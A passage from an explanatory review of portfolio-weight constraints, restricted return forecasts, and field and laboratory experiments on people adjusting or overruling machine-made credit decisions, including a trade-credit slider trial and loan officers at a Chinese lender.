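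The formula is incomplete for caps. *A Note on "Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios"*, a 2019 correction by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, adds a fourth term, −2m(d′1)(11′), where m is the upper limit. This term subtracts the same amount from every entry of the matrix. Since the weights add up to 1, it lowers every portfolio's variance equally and leaves the choice of weights unchanged. If the investor in the example caps A at 80%, she holds 80% of A and 20% of B, with an estimated variance of 0.0452. The original formula gives the same weights but a variance of 0.0708, which the fourth term corrects to 0.0452.

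The omission had also invalidated the proof of a second result, except when the only limit was a ban on short sales. The result is that, if returns follow a normal distribution, the adjusted matrix best fits the data among all covariance matrices whose minimum-variance portfolio obeys the limits. Jagannathan and colleagues showed that this holds once the formula includes the missing term. An investor who sets limits is therefore choosing as if she knew that the true minimum-variance portfolio obeyed them.

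### When the ban helped and when it hurt

Jagannathan and Ma first tested the ban on short sales in simulated markets, where they knew the true covariances. In the version that most resembled the New York Stock Exchange, the ban was wrong because the true minimum-variance portfolio included large short positions. With 30 stocks and 60 months of returns, the ban still lowered the portfolio's true standard deviation by 17%, but with 360 months it raised the standard deviation by 8%. With 300 stocks and 360 months, the ban lowered risk by 25%, although it would have raised risk by 79% for an investor who knew the true covariances.

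The ban began to hurt at about 120 months of data for 30 stocks and 450 months for 300. Few investors have 37 years of returns on 300 companies, and the companies are likely to have changed over that time.

They then used real stocks. Each April from 1968 to 1998, they picked 500 large US stocks at random, estimated the covariances from the previous 60 months, and held the resulting portfolios for a year. The table gives the annual standard deviation of the portfolios' returns over those holding periods.

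| Covariance estimate | No limits | No short sales | No short sales, 2% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariances, monthly returns | no unique solution | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| One-factor model | 11.7% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Three-factor model | 11.4% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Ledoit's shrinkage estimator | 10.8% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Sample covariances, daily returns | 10.6% | 12.3% | 12.3% |

Factor models simplify the covariance matrix by assuming that a few common influences explain how stocks move together. Ledoit's estimator averages the sample covariances with those from a one-factor model.

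With the ban in place, the crudest estimate did about as well as the most refined, and its portfolio was far less risky than one holding equal amounts of all 500 stocks, which had a risk of 17.5%. The test can't measure how much the ban itself improved on that estimate, because 60 months of returns are too few to identify a single minimum-variance portfolio of 500 stocks. The ban raised risk by 8% to 16% for every estimate that allowed a comparison. Adding a cap made little difference.

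The title's claim that wrong constraints help holds for investors with poor estimates. An investor who was free to sell short would have done better to improve the estimates and drop the ban on short selling, but her short positions would have come to 81% of the portfolio's value with Ledoit's estimator and 122% with daily returns. The standard deviations don't account for the cost of borrowing that many shares.

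The ban on short positions slightly improved the best estimate when Jagannathan and Ma built portfolios to track the S&P 500 index instead, reducing the typical gap from the index from 2.94% to 2.78% a year. Tracking an index doesn't require canceling the market's movements, so the large hedges that the ban rules out are of little use. This fits Green and Hollifield's account of where true short positions come from.

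### Allowing some short sales

A total ban on short selling is the strictest of a range of limits. Fan, Zhang and Yu (2012), in *Vast Portfolio Selection With Gross-Exposure Constraints*, studied a limit on gross exposure, the sum of the weights with minus signs ignored. If the limit, c, is 1, the investor cannot sell short at all. If c is 2, she can hold up to 150% in long positions and 50% in short ones.

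The limit restricts how far estimation errors can add up. The error in a portfolio's estimated variance is the sum of wᵢ × wⱼ × (error in Sᵢⱼ) over all pairs. If no entry of the matrix is wrong by more than a, that sum cannot exceed a × c², however many stocks there are. In the two-asset example, the covariance was wrong by 0.008 and the unrestricted portfolio had a gross exposure of 1.67. Its estimated variance could therefore have been wrong by up to 0.022, and the actual error was 0.007. The ban lowers that maximum to 0.008.

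A tighter limit makes the estimated risk more reliable but leaves fewer portfolios to choose from. Fan and colleagues measured this tradeoff on 600 US stocks from 2003 to 2007. They used two years of daily returns for each estimate and rebalanced monthly.

| Gross-exposure limit | Risk, sample covariances | Risk, factor model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no short sales) | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 8.3% |
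| 3 | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 12.2% | 8.7% |

The ban on short selling beat the loosest limit when the estimates were poor, but a limit of 2 beat both. Fan and colleagues conclude that a total ban leaves the portfolio with too little diversification. Under the ban it held 53 stocks on average, while at a limit of 2 it held 123 and shorted another 67. An investor could not have known beforehand that 2 would be the best of these limits, but she could have compared several on past data, as Fan and colleagues recommend.

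A ban on short selling does more harm when the assets are themselves diversified portfolios, whose covariances are easier to estimate. On 100 such portfolios, Fan and colleagues found a risk of 10.1% with the ban and 7.8% with no limits on the weights. Jagannathan and Ma had found the same pattern in 25 portfolios. With sample covariances, the Sharpe ratio (average return above cash per unit of risk) was 0.46 with the ban and 0.60 without it.

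### Limits and newer estimators

Covariance estimates have kept improving, so weight limits have less estimation error to correct. *Mens* (2026) reports a new shrinkage method that adjusts different parts of the matrix by different amounts. On 200 S&P 500 stocks between 2013 and 2018, the minimum-variance portfolio had a risk of 9.4% with this method, compared with 11.0% with ordinary shrinkage. This reduction is about as large as the gap between Jagannathan and Ma's best unrestricted portfolios and their restricted ones, but it came from a better estimate rather than a limit.

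*Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (2026) compared nine covariance estimators on 100 assets. Portfolio construction affected performance more than the choice of estimator did. Shrinking the covariance matrix towards one in which all covariances are zero narrowed the gaps between methods, mainly by helping portfolios with few or no constraints. This agrees with the older finding that shrinkage and limits on weights have partly the same effect.

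For investors who cannot sell short, a better covariance estimator may not be worth the effort. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (2025) cites several studies in which plain sample covariances often performed about as well as cleaned-up ones when short selling was banned, as Jagannathan and Ma also found.

The evidence that a total ban reduces risk is therefore weak once an investor has a good estimator, but the evidence for a moderate limit is stronger. In Fan and colleagues' factor-model results, tightening the limit from 8, which was too loose to restrict the portfolio, to 2 still reduced risk from 8.7% to 8.3%.

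### Sign restrictions on return forecasts

Expected returns are harder to estimate than covariances. When Jagannathan and Ma also used past average returns to choose among the 25 portfolios, the Sharpe ratio was 0.06 without limits. A ban on short sales raised it to 0.45, no better than minimising variance under the same ban without using the averages.

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, asked whether simple rules from theory could make return forecasts useful. They took 12 variables that researchers had proposed as predictors of the US stock market, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. For each month they fitted a regression to earlier data only, forecast the market's return above the interest rate on cash, and compared the forecast with the average return up to that date. Their measure was

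out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecast) / (sum of squared errors of the historical average).

A positive value means that the predictor beat the historical average.

They imposed two restrictions. If the regression gave a predictor the wrong sign, they ignored the predictor and used the historical average. If the forecast was negative, they replaced it with zero, reasoning that investors would not hold shares they expected to return less than cash.

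The early 1930s show why this could help. Share prices were very low relative to earnings, which in theory points to high future returns. But the regression forecast that shares would do worse than cash, because the limited data available had produced a negative coefficient that few investors would have trusted.

| Predictor (monthly forecasts) | No restriction | Sign of coefficient | No negative forecasts | Both |
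|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends / price | −0.65% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Ten-year average earnings / price | 0.33% | 0.42% | 0.38% | 0.43% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52% | 0.51% | 0.57% | 0.55% |
| Consumption relative to wealth | −1.36% | −1.36% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Corporate bond yield − Treasury yield | −0.19% | −0.19% | −0.19% | −0.19% |

Five of the 12 predictors beat the historical average without restrictions, and eight did with both restrictions. Campbell and Thompson write that the restrictions never made a forecast worse, but their results include a few tiny declines in accuracy, such as the one for the Treasury bill rate.

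Monthly stock returns are so erratic that even an R² this small can be valuable. Campbell and Thompson show that using a forecast raises an investor's average return by a proportion roughly equal to R² divided by the market's squared Sharpe ratio. For the ten-year earnings measure, that is 0.43% / 1.2%, or about 36%. Part of the extra return is a reward for taking more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs.

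In Koklev's credit data, correct direction rules rarely improved accuracy. Stock returns contain far more noise, so a regression is more likely to get a sign wrong by accident, and a rule has more errors to correct. Campbell and Thompson's test favors the rules, though, because they took the expected signs from theory but checked them against the whole sample up to 2005. A forecaster in 1930 would have had the theory but not the later data.

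They also fixed the size of the effect as well as its sign. In one version, the forecast return equalled the ten-year earnings yield, so nothing had to be estimated from past returns. Its monthly R² was 0.97%, compared with 0.43% under the sign rules. However, the same treatment of dividends did badly from 1980 to 2005, with an R² of −0.54%. Companies had begun to return more of their cash by buying back shares, so dividends no longer measured what shareholders received, and the fixed rule could not adjust unless someone revised it.

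### Views weighted by confidence

A sign restriction has the same effect whether the expert is 60% or 99% sure of it. *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies* (Black and Litterman, 1991) describes an alternative in which the expert states how confident she is and the model weights her opinion accordingly.

Black and Litterman were dissatisfied with "artificial constraints" on portfolio weights. When they fed historical average returns into a standard optimiser, it proposed large long and short positions. When they banned short sales, it put money into only 2 of the 14 bond and stock markets. They argued that once a weight reaches its limit, the optimiser no longer balances risk and return across all the assets.

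Their method starts from the expected returns at which investors would together be willing to hold every asset in the amount that exists. An investor with no opinions gets those returns and therefore holds the market portfolio, apart from an adjustment for currencies. She then adds views, such as "A will beat B by two percentage points", and gives each one a variance that expresses her uncertainty. For a single view, the model moves the expected gap between A and B from its starting value towards hers by the fraction

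u / (u + v),

where v is the variance of her view and u is the model's uncertainty about the gap before it takes her view into account.

In their three-asset example, A, B and C all start with an expected return of 1%, and u is 4.2. If the investor is certain that A will beat B by 2 points, the expected returns become 3.9%, 1.9% and 2.9%. C rises, although she has no opinion about it, because it tends to move with A. If she gives her view a variance of 1, the expected gap between A and B is 4.2 / 5.2, or 81%, of the 2 points she predicted. That is a gap of 1.6 points, with expected returns of 3.3%, 1.7% and 2.5%. With a variance of 4.2, the gap would be half of what she predicted.

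Weighting an opinion by the expert's confidence makes better use of a doubtful opinion than an all-or-nothing rule does, if the expert can judge her own confidence. Overconfidence produces the extreme positions that the method was supposed to prevent. When Black and Litterman entered the forecasts of Goldman's own economists with complete confidence, the model put 108% of the portfolio into Australian bonds and −65% into French ones. When they lowered the confidence, the positions shrank to 42% and −21%.

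There is also little evidence here that weighting views by confidence improves returns. Black and Litterman simulated three investment strategies over the ten years to 1991, but they assigned full confidence to the views in every strategy, so the simulations did not test confidence weighting.

The Black-Litterman method does not guarantee any bound on a position. Michaud, Esch and Michaud, who favour a rival technique, object in *Deconstructing Black-Litterman* (2013) that its portfolios are often impossible to hold in practice because they contain large short or leveraged positions. A ban on short positions or a cap on position sizes excludes such holdings however sure the expert is, and a compliance officer can check it without knowing her views. An investor can add either restriction to the method, but doing so produces the lopsided portfolios that its inventors wanted to avoid.

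## Letting trade creditors adjust a machine-made credit line

An expert can also change a model's answers case by case. Past records are a poor guide to whether this helps, because lenders that allow such changes tend to differ from other lenders in their staff, pay and customers. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) avoided this problem in *Machine + Man* by running a randomised experiment on 428 companies that sell goods on credit.

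A supplier gives trade credit when it delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. This credit usually carries no interest, so customers borrow as much as they can, and the supplier's main decision is how large a credit line to allow.

### The slider

All 428 suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a credit-information company. Each month they upload what every customer owes and how late the payments are. A neural network trained to separate late payers from punctual ones uses these pooled records and other data to score each customer from 0 to 100. Credit2B calculates the largest credit line a customer's trade volume would justify with a perfect score, then reduces it according to the actual score.

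Most suppliers wanted a Credit2B report on file before they approved a loan. Many also limited how far their credit staff could depart from the machine-made credit line. Some allowed no departures, and others allowed small ones or required a senior manager's approval.

In November 2018 the researchers randomly chose about half of the companies to receive a slider. It started at the recommended credit line, and users could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive". An email and a webinar told them to move it if they had their own information about a customer. Neither group of companies knew about the experiment.

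Moving the slider changed the figure in the credit report, so the new line still met the employer's paperwork requirements. Credit2B did not save the slider movements. The slider gave credit staff more control but probably left their managers with less, because a manager who later read the report might not know that anyone had changed the model's figure.

Costello and colleagues compared changes over time in the two groups:

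effect = (after − before, with slider) − (after − before, without slider)

If late payments fell from 40% to 35% with the slider and from 40% to 38% without it, the estimated effect would be −3 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a seasonal slowdown.

### Large increases and small cuts

The researchers had no record of the slider's movements, so they had to infer its use from the loans. They measured the gap between each loan and the recommended line as a percentage of the line. If the recommended line was $10,000, a $5,000 loan and a $15,000 loan would both have a gap of 50%.

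The average gap was already about 51% in both groups before the experiment. It then grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it, or by 13 points more in a comparison of loans to the same customer in the same month. Suppliers without the slider were clearly not following the model closely, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with the model's.

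Loans above the recommended line moved about 49 points further from it, while loans below it moved only about 8 points further. Costello and colleagues found no change in total lending, and infer that suppliers made many small cuts to fund a few large increases. The upward moves were larger partly because a supplier can't cut a line by more than 100% but can raise it by any amount. The estimate for total lending also doesn't establish that it stayed the same, since it is compatible with anything from a 30% fall to a 32% rise.

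### Later payments and scores

The researchers tested whether the suppliers had moved credit towards the right customers by weighting each customer by its share of the supplier's lending in December 2018 and following the weighted averages until February 2019. A supplier scores better on this measure by foreseeing that a customer's payments will improve. Lending more to a customer who always pays on time would not change the score.

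The share of credit that became overdue fell by 13 percentage points more with the slider than without. That is a large effect for two months, given that about 40% of customers were behind on their payments at the start. The share of loans sent to debt collectors fell by 0.6 points more, but the full size of that effect is hard to believe because the starting rate was only about 0.5%.

Customers' average credit score from Experian, a separate company, rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale. Credit2B's own score rose by 2.5 points more, but Costello and colleagues trust it less because a larger credit line might itself raise that score.

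The selective labels problem is milder here than in consumer lending. Most adjustments changed the size of a line rather than refusing credit, so the researchers could still see how customers paid after a cut.

### Which customers the suppliers judged well

The table shows how much more each measure changed with the slider than without it. Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant at the 5% level.

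| Customers | Overdue share (percentage points) | Experian score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 | +2.8 |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −17.8 | +3.9 |
| Private firms with social media accounts | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| Public companies | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Customers with few suppliers | −5.1 | +0.5 |
| Customers with many suppliers | +24.9 | −0.8 |

Discretion helped with private firms that had no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. The model had little information about these firms because they also don't publish financial statements, while a supplier might talk to them every week. Comments that suppliers uploaded to Credit2B include a rumour that one customer had lost its own largest customer, and an email in which another customer admitted to being short of cash but promised to pay eventually. Suppliers with the slider had written comments on 18% of the loans with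 large gaps and 6% of those with small gaps.

The slider made no measurable difference to payments by public companies or by private firms with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already used newer sources of information, which left less for people to add. But suppliers with the slider hardly changed their lending to private firms with accounts, so their staff may have had useful information about those customers and not acted on it.

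The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their directions. Every customer has either few suppliers or many, so the result for all customers should normally fall between the results for those two groups, but it is better than both. Sampling error or differences in the mix of customers between suppliers could explain this.

### When a riskier customer is worth having

Credit risk seems to have worsened among customers with more than the median number of suppliers. The clearer signs are a 0.2-point rise in loans sent to collectors and a 1.2-point fall in Credit2B's score. The 25-point rise in the overdue share is not quite significant at the 5% level, and the fall in the Experian score could easily be due to chance.

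Suppliers compete for these customers, and a generous credit line can win an order. Orders grew faster for suppliers with the slider. Costello and colleagues report a 68% difference, but their estimate is 0.68 on a logarithmic scale, which means orders nearly doubled relative to the other group. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 4% to 270%. The order data are also totals for each supplier, so they can't show whether the customers who paid worse were the ones who ordered more.

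If they were, the suppliers may still have been right to lend. Suppose raising a customer's line from $10,000 to $20,000 would win a supplier orders from a rival but increase the chance that the customer never pays from 4% to 8%.

| | $10,000 line | $20,000 line |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of non-payment | 4% | 8% |
| Expected profit if goods cost 70% of the price | $2,600 | $4,400 |
| Expected profit if goods cost 95% of the price | $100 | −$600 |

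The larger line is a mistake only for the supplier with thin margins, though it would look like a mistake in both cases to anyone who considered credit risk alone. Credit2B's model predicts late payment and takes the customer's expected demand into account, but it isn't designed to find the line that earns the supplier the most. Costello and colleagues suggest that the staff were pursuing sales as well as punctual payment. The researchers had no data on margins, so they could not check whether the extra orders were worth the extra risk.

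They also could not see how the suppliers paid their credit staff. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards* reports that when loan officers earned more from making loans, they made more of them, more borrowers defaulted, and the additional loans lost money. A supplier that wants more orders could reduce this risk by including its margins in the credit line formula and using the slider only for facts that the model lacks.

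### A new power or a reminder?

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that the slider worked by letting staff use private information. Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the model and often did, so the slider may only have reminded some of them that they could. He also notes that the gap grew nearly three times as much for newer customers as for established ones. If suppliers were using knowledge from years of trading, it would more likely have grown more for established customers.

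Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past transactions from which to judge them. That is plausible, but it would mean that the valuable knowledge comes from initial checks rather than long acquaintance. The researchers also note that different suppliers adjusted the same customer's line by very different amounts in the same month. They see this as evidence of private information, but inconsistent judgment would produce the same pattern. The better payments are evidence against pure inconsistency. They are not evidence against Sutherland's explanation, because a reminder could also prompt people to use what they know. If the slider did work as a reminder, its effect might fade as users got used to it, and two months of results are too few to show whether it would.

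The researchers did not register their customer groups in advance, which leaves room for chance findings. To check the groups, they had an algorithm search for the customers for whom lending changed most. It picked out private firms with at most one social media account and at least four suppliers, which fits the groups they had chosen. This check covers where suppliers used their discretion and does not test whether they used it well.

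Trade credit also differs from most bank lending because the loans are short and repeated, and the lender profits from the goods rather than from interest. By contrast, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies small-business lending in which loan officers decide whether to approve each application after an AI model has processed it. Credit2B introduced its neural network in 2017, and staff might have less to add to a newer system. For example, a current language model could read suppliers' written comments, but it would not have access to unwritten rumours.

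These figures come from the working paper of October 2019. In the abstract of the published article, *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) again report lower credit risk and more orders for suppliers with the slider. They add that the effects were "more pronounced" for customers without social media accounts and in competitive markets. In the working paper, however, payments got worse in competitive markets, which conflicts with the reading that discretion reduced risk most there.

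### Why people accept a model they can adjust

Credit2B's subscribers had already chosen to pay for a model, but staff elsewhere may ignore a model that they know makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust it.

In a university laboratory, 288 people predicted real high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

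The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose a model they couldn't change. The share was 71% when they could change it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2.

A third experiment tested whether limiting adjustments improves forecasts. After a first round and feedback on their errors, participants chose a method for the second round. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the forecasts unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted them freely were wrong by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5. These groups may have differed in skill because people chose their own method. But the researchers randomly offered some people limited adjustment and others free adjustment, and those offered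 the limited option made smaller errors. Limited adjustment therefore helped mainly by getting people to use the model, since their changes did little to improve its forecasts.

Two later experiments support the finding that people are more willing to use a model they can adjust. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 74% of participants chose the model when they could adjust it and 51% when they could not. Showing people how the model worked made no clear difference, with 64% choosing it when they could see its logic and 60% when they could not. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also replicated the original result, but found that letting people contribute to the model's design increased their willingness to use it much less than letting them change its output.

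The people forecasting students' results had no information that the model lacked, so a tight limit did little harm to their accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that such a limit could reduce accuracy when people have important information of their own. A supplier that allowed changes of only 5% would have blocked most of the large increases in the slider experiment, including any based on good private information. The supplier could instead set a narrow range for public companies and a wide one for private firms about which the model has little data.

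## Giving loan officers the final say at a Chinese lender

At the Chinese small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied, loan officers decide whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An AI model makes a recommendation on each point, which the officers are free to ignore. They have more control than the credit staff who used the slider, which let them change the size of a credit line.

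The company, in Zhejiang province, has twice changed who makes its loan decisions. Loan officers judged applications from 2016 to 2020. In 2021 the company handed every decision to a model. In mid-2023 it hired new officers and gave them authority over the model, which had been rejecting so many applicants that the business could not grow.

The trouble came from a cap on interest rates. A lender can profit from risky borrowers if it charges them enough interest. Suppose its funds cost 4% a year, and a borrower who defaults pays no interest and returns only 40% of a one-year loan. At an interest rate of 24%, the lender breaks even when about 24% of borrowers default, but at 12%, it breaks even when about 11% do. A lender with an accurate model will refuse everyone above the break-even risk, so a lower cap means more refusals. Loan officers can help only by finding refused applicants who are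 safer than the model predicts.

The caps are still tightening. Caixin Global's *China caps borrowing costs charged by micro-loan companies* (2026) reports a limit of 24% a year on the total cost of micro-loan companies' loans, falling to about 12% by the end of 2027. The Zhejiang lender's officers charged 14.5% on average in 2024, so the lender will have to make many of its loans cheaper if the rule covers it.

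### The half-hour interview

A "customer officer", who brings in applications, helps the applicant with the paperwork. The model then analyses more than 20,000 variables, including central-bank credit records and the applicant's spending, and recommends approval or refusal. It also proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal.

A loan officer reads the model's report and meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. The loan officer asks about anything unclear, makes the decision and records the reasons. Approved clients get a credit line, which they draw on four times on average.

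Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The average credit line was 161,846 yuan (about $22,000) at 14.5% interest for 25 months. The model had proposed 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months, so the officers were more generous on all three terms. The model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans.

### Computing a profit that nobody earned

For each drawing, the lender's profit is

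profit = present value of all payments and recoveries − amount lent.

Chen and colleagues compute this from actual payments, discounted at the rate at which Chinese banks lend to each other. They then estimate what the same borrower would have yielded on the model's terms. They assume that he would have drawn less if his limit had been lower, in proportion, and would have repaid or defaulted in the same way. They apply the model's interest rate to the smaller sum. The officer's contribution is

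(profit on the officer's terms − profit on the model's terms) / amount actually drawn.

In the paper's worked example, the model proposed a limit of 100,000 yuan, the officer allowed 200,000, and the borrower drew 100,000. The paper assumes the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 under the model's limit because it was half the officer's, although the model's limit would have covered the full 100,000. The figures in the last column below do not rely on that assumption.

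| | Officer's terms | Model's terms, half the drawing | Model's terms, same drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 13.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Amount drawn (yuan) | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Profit (yuan) | 5,933 | 3,491 | 6,982 |
| Officer's contribution | | +2.44% | −1.05% |

Whether the officer made or lost the company money depends on how much this man would have borrowed under a lower limit. This affects the whole study, because most of the variation in contributions that the changed terms can explain comes from differences between the officer's limit and the model's. Most of the loans were profitable, so the method credits officers for nearly any increase in the limit.

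### More gains than losses, but a lower average

On this measure, officers' changes lowered profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount drawn, even though they raised it on 52% of the loans, because the average loss was larger than the average gain. For example, if 52 of 100 loans each gained 4 percentage points, the other 48 would need to lose only about 5.4 points each to bring the average to −0.5.

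The formula itself makes large losses more likely than large gains. If the officer and the model set the same interest rate, her contribution is

profit per yuan drawn × (1 − model's limit / officer's limit).

If a borrower repays and yields 10% on what he draws, an officer who doubles the model's limit contributes a gain of 5%, and no increase can gain more than 10%. Cutting the limit to a third contributes a loss of 20%. If the borrower defaults and the lender loses half of the money, doubling the limit contributes −25%. After Chen and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of contributions at each end, the values still ranged from −27% to +11%.

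The lender earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, slightly less than the estimated 13,377 it would have earned on the model's terms. Neither figure includes the officers' pay.

In a revised version from May 2026, the officers' estimated effect changes from negative to positive. The model had proposed very high interest rates for many of the applicants it would have refused, and those applicants might never have accepted such rates. Chen and colleagues now assume that the lender would have charged the previous month's average rate on the money for those loans. Under this assumption, officers add 0.2% on average and improve 57% of loans, for a gain of 1,044 yuan per loan.

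Neither version quite matches the lender's choice. If the lender had followed the model, it would have refused those applicants, and a company held back by too many refusals might have had nobody else to lend to. In that case, the profit on an overruled refusal should be compared with zero. Chen and colleagues report that these loans earned less than the ones the model had also approved, but they don't give the amount, so it remains unclear whether overruling the model's refusals was profitable.

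### Good and bad reasons to depart from the model

For someone designing such a system, the circumstances in which officers help or harm matter more than the average. The table shows how much the officer's contribution differs between loans with and without a given feature, in percentage points of the amount drawn.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
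|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote long comments | 27% | +0.52 | +0.40 | +0.65 |
| Comments mention family support | 8% | +0.86 | +0.41 | +1.34 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit | 8% | +0.60 | +0.42 | +0.84 |
| Comments mention suppliers or customers | 2% | +0.51 | +0.65 | +0.35 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Officer and borrower share a home province | 5% | −1.05 | −1.58 | −0.40 |
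| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 55% | −0.70 | −0.55 | −1.01 |
| Last working hour on Friday | 3% | −0.63 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.39 | −1.01 | −2.03 |
| Industry unfamiliar to the officer | 22% | −0.68 | −0.43 | −1.34 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.24 | 0.0 | −0.65 |
| Half-hour before dinner | 8% | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.53 |

The first five rows concern soft information. One officer noted that a food processor's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another found that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. An explanation for a lawsuit was worth 1.1 points when the officer overruled the model's refusal, but made no clear difference when the model had also approved the loan. One would expect this if the model had counted the lawsuit against the applicant and the officer had learned that it was harmless.

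By contrast, officers made worse changes when they had fallen behind on their approval targets or shared a home province with the borrower. Their bonuses depended partly on how many loans they approved, and the company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in their meeting room. Changes by officers from the borrower's home province did the most damage when they overruled a refusal.

Chen and colleagues also report a loss of 0.9 points when the officer's interest rate was no higher than the one the customer officer had suggested. They read such a rate as a sign of friendship between the two officers. But a lower rate reduces profit by definition, whatever the motive. The May 2026 version omits this measure.

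These effects are small compared with the spread of contributions, which has a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With all features included, the analysis explains only about 3% of the variation, so a manager could not use the table to predict which individual overrides will go wrong.

### Paying officers for quality as well as quantity

The company had no formal policy for assessing loan officers until July 2024, when it began giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their approvals over the previous 12 months. An officer who did a favour for someone from home could now expect it to hurt their assessment.

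The loss associated with a shared home province shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4, and the gain associated with family support tripled. But officers did even worse with borrowers who had other loans, and in industries they didn't know. Chen and colleagues suggest that worrying about quality made each decision more demanding and officers more prone to error on complicated files. The pressure from lagging behind colleagues also grew. The number of approvals still made up half of the officers' assessment, and hurried approvals could now count against them.

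The timing fits the new policy, but the study has no comparison group of officers who stayed on the old one. The officers had been hired only since mid-2023, so they were also gaining experience. Chen and colleagues also left out 6,730 loans that had not yet matured, probably more from the later months, so the borrowers in the two halves of the year may differ.

### Which findings survive

The data leave out every application that an officer rejected, a form of the selective labels problem. The 61% is therefore a share of approved loans, and can't be used to work out how often officers overruled the model. They may have approved nearly all the applicants the model rejected, or only a few they selected carefully.

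Miao Liu, an accounting researcher at Boston College who discussed the paper at a conference, argues that this gap probably exaggerates the value of soft information. The data include loans that officers approved after hearing that the family would help, but omit those they refused after hearing something worrying. The gap may understate the effects of personal ties and targets, since the missing refusals probably came from stricter officers. Liu suggests counting the applicants whom the model approved but officers rejected. He would worry little if they made up less than 5% of applications, but would want much stronger caveats at 20% or 30%.

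He is more troubled by the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the model's terms. Suppose an officer doubles a limit to 200,000 yuan, and the borrower takes it all and defaults, costing the lender 100,000. With a limit of 100,000, the borrower would have repaid and earned the lender 10,000. The officer's decision therefore cost 110,000 yuan, but the method assumes the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, and so records a cost of only 50,000.

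The May 2026 version includes several tests of these assumptions. The table below starts from estimates that include all the features together. The second column leaves out loans in default. The third assumes that borrowers would have drawn the same amount on the model's terms, up to its limit. The last column gives the percentage difference in actual profit between loans with similar estimated profit on the model's terms. An asterisk marks results that are not significant at the 5% level.

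| Feature of the loan | Main estimate | No defaults | Same drawing | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comments | +0.29 | +0.19* | +0.17* | +13% |
| Family support | +0.36 | +0.33* | +0.13* | +3%* |
| Shared home province | −1.17 | −1.09 | −0.89 | 0%* |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.56 | −0.64 | −0.41 | −13% |
| Officer behind colleagues | −0.64 | −0.68 | −0.41 | −9% |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.44 | −1.46 | −0.57 | −13% |
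| Busiest hours of the day | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.10* | −1%* |

The harm from approval pressure holds up in every test, as does the harm when the customer officer works in a remote area. Loan officers have to judge how far they can rely on the customer officer, which is harder at a distance. The result for borrowers with loans elsewhere is equally consistent, but its meaning is less settled. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues treated these loans as a sign of complexity and, largely because of this one measure, ranked cognitive limits as the most important of their three causes. In May 2026, they treated the same loans as a sign of algorithm aversion, reasoning that officers were overruling a model that handles such cases better.

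The evidence for soft information is weaker. Its estimated effects are all positive, but most are too small to distinguish from chance under the assumption that borrowers would have drawn the same amount anyway.

Fatigue has the least support. Time of day is a poor measure of tiredness, because the work may also change over the day. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* discounts a similar pattern in nurses' urgency ratings for this reason. Other lending research does point towards fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* summarises a study of 26,501 credit applications in which approvals fell around midday. *Making sense of soft information* (2018) found that soft information led to worse loans at a credit union when officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays.

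### The same facts, read by officers and by a machine

The officers in Chen and colleagues' study already had a model's advice. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examines how officers use recorded facts without a model, using loans from another Chinese small-business lender between 2011 and 2015. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so the officers' main decision was the size of the loan. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random, and Liu could see all the recorded information that the officers saw.

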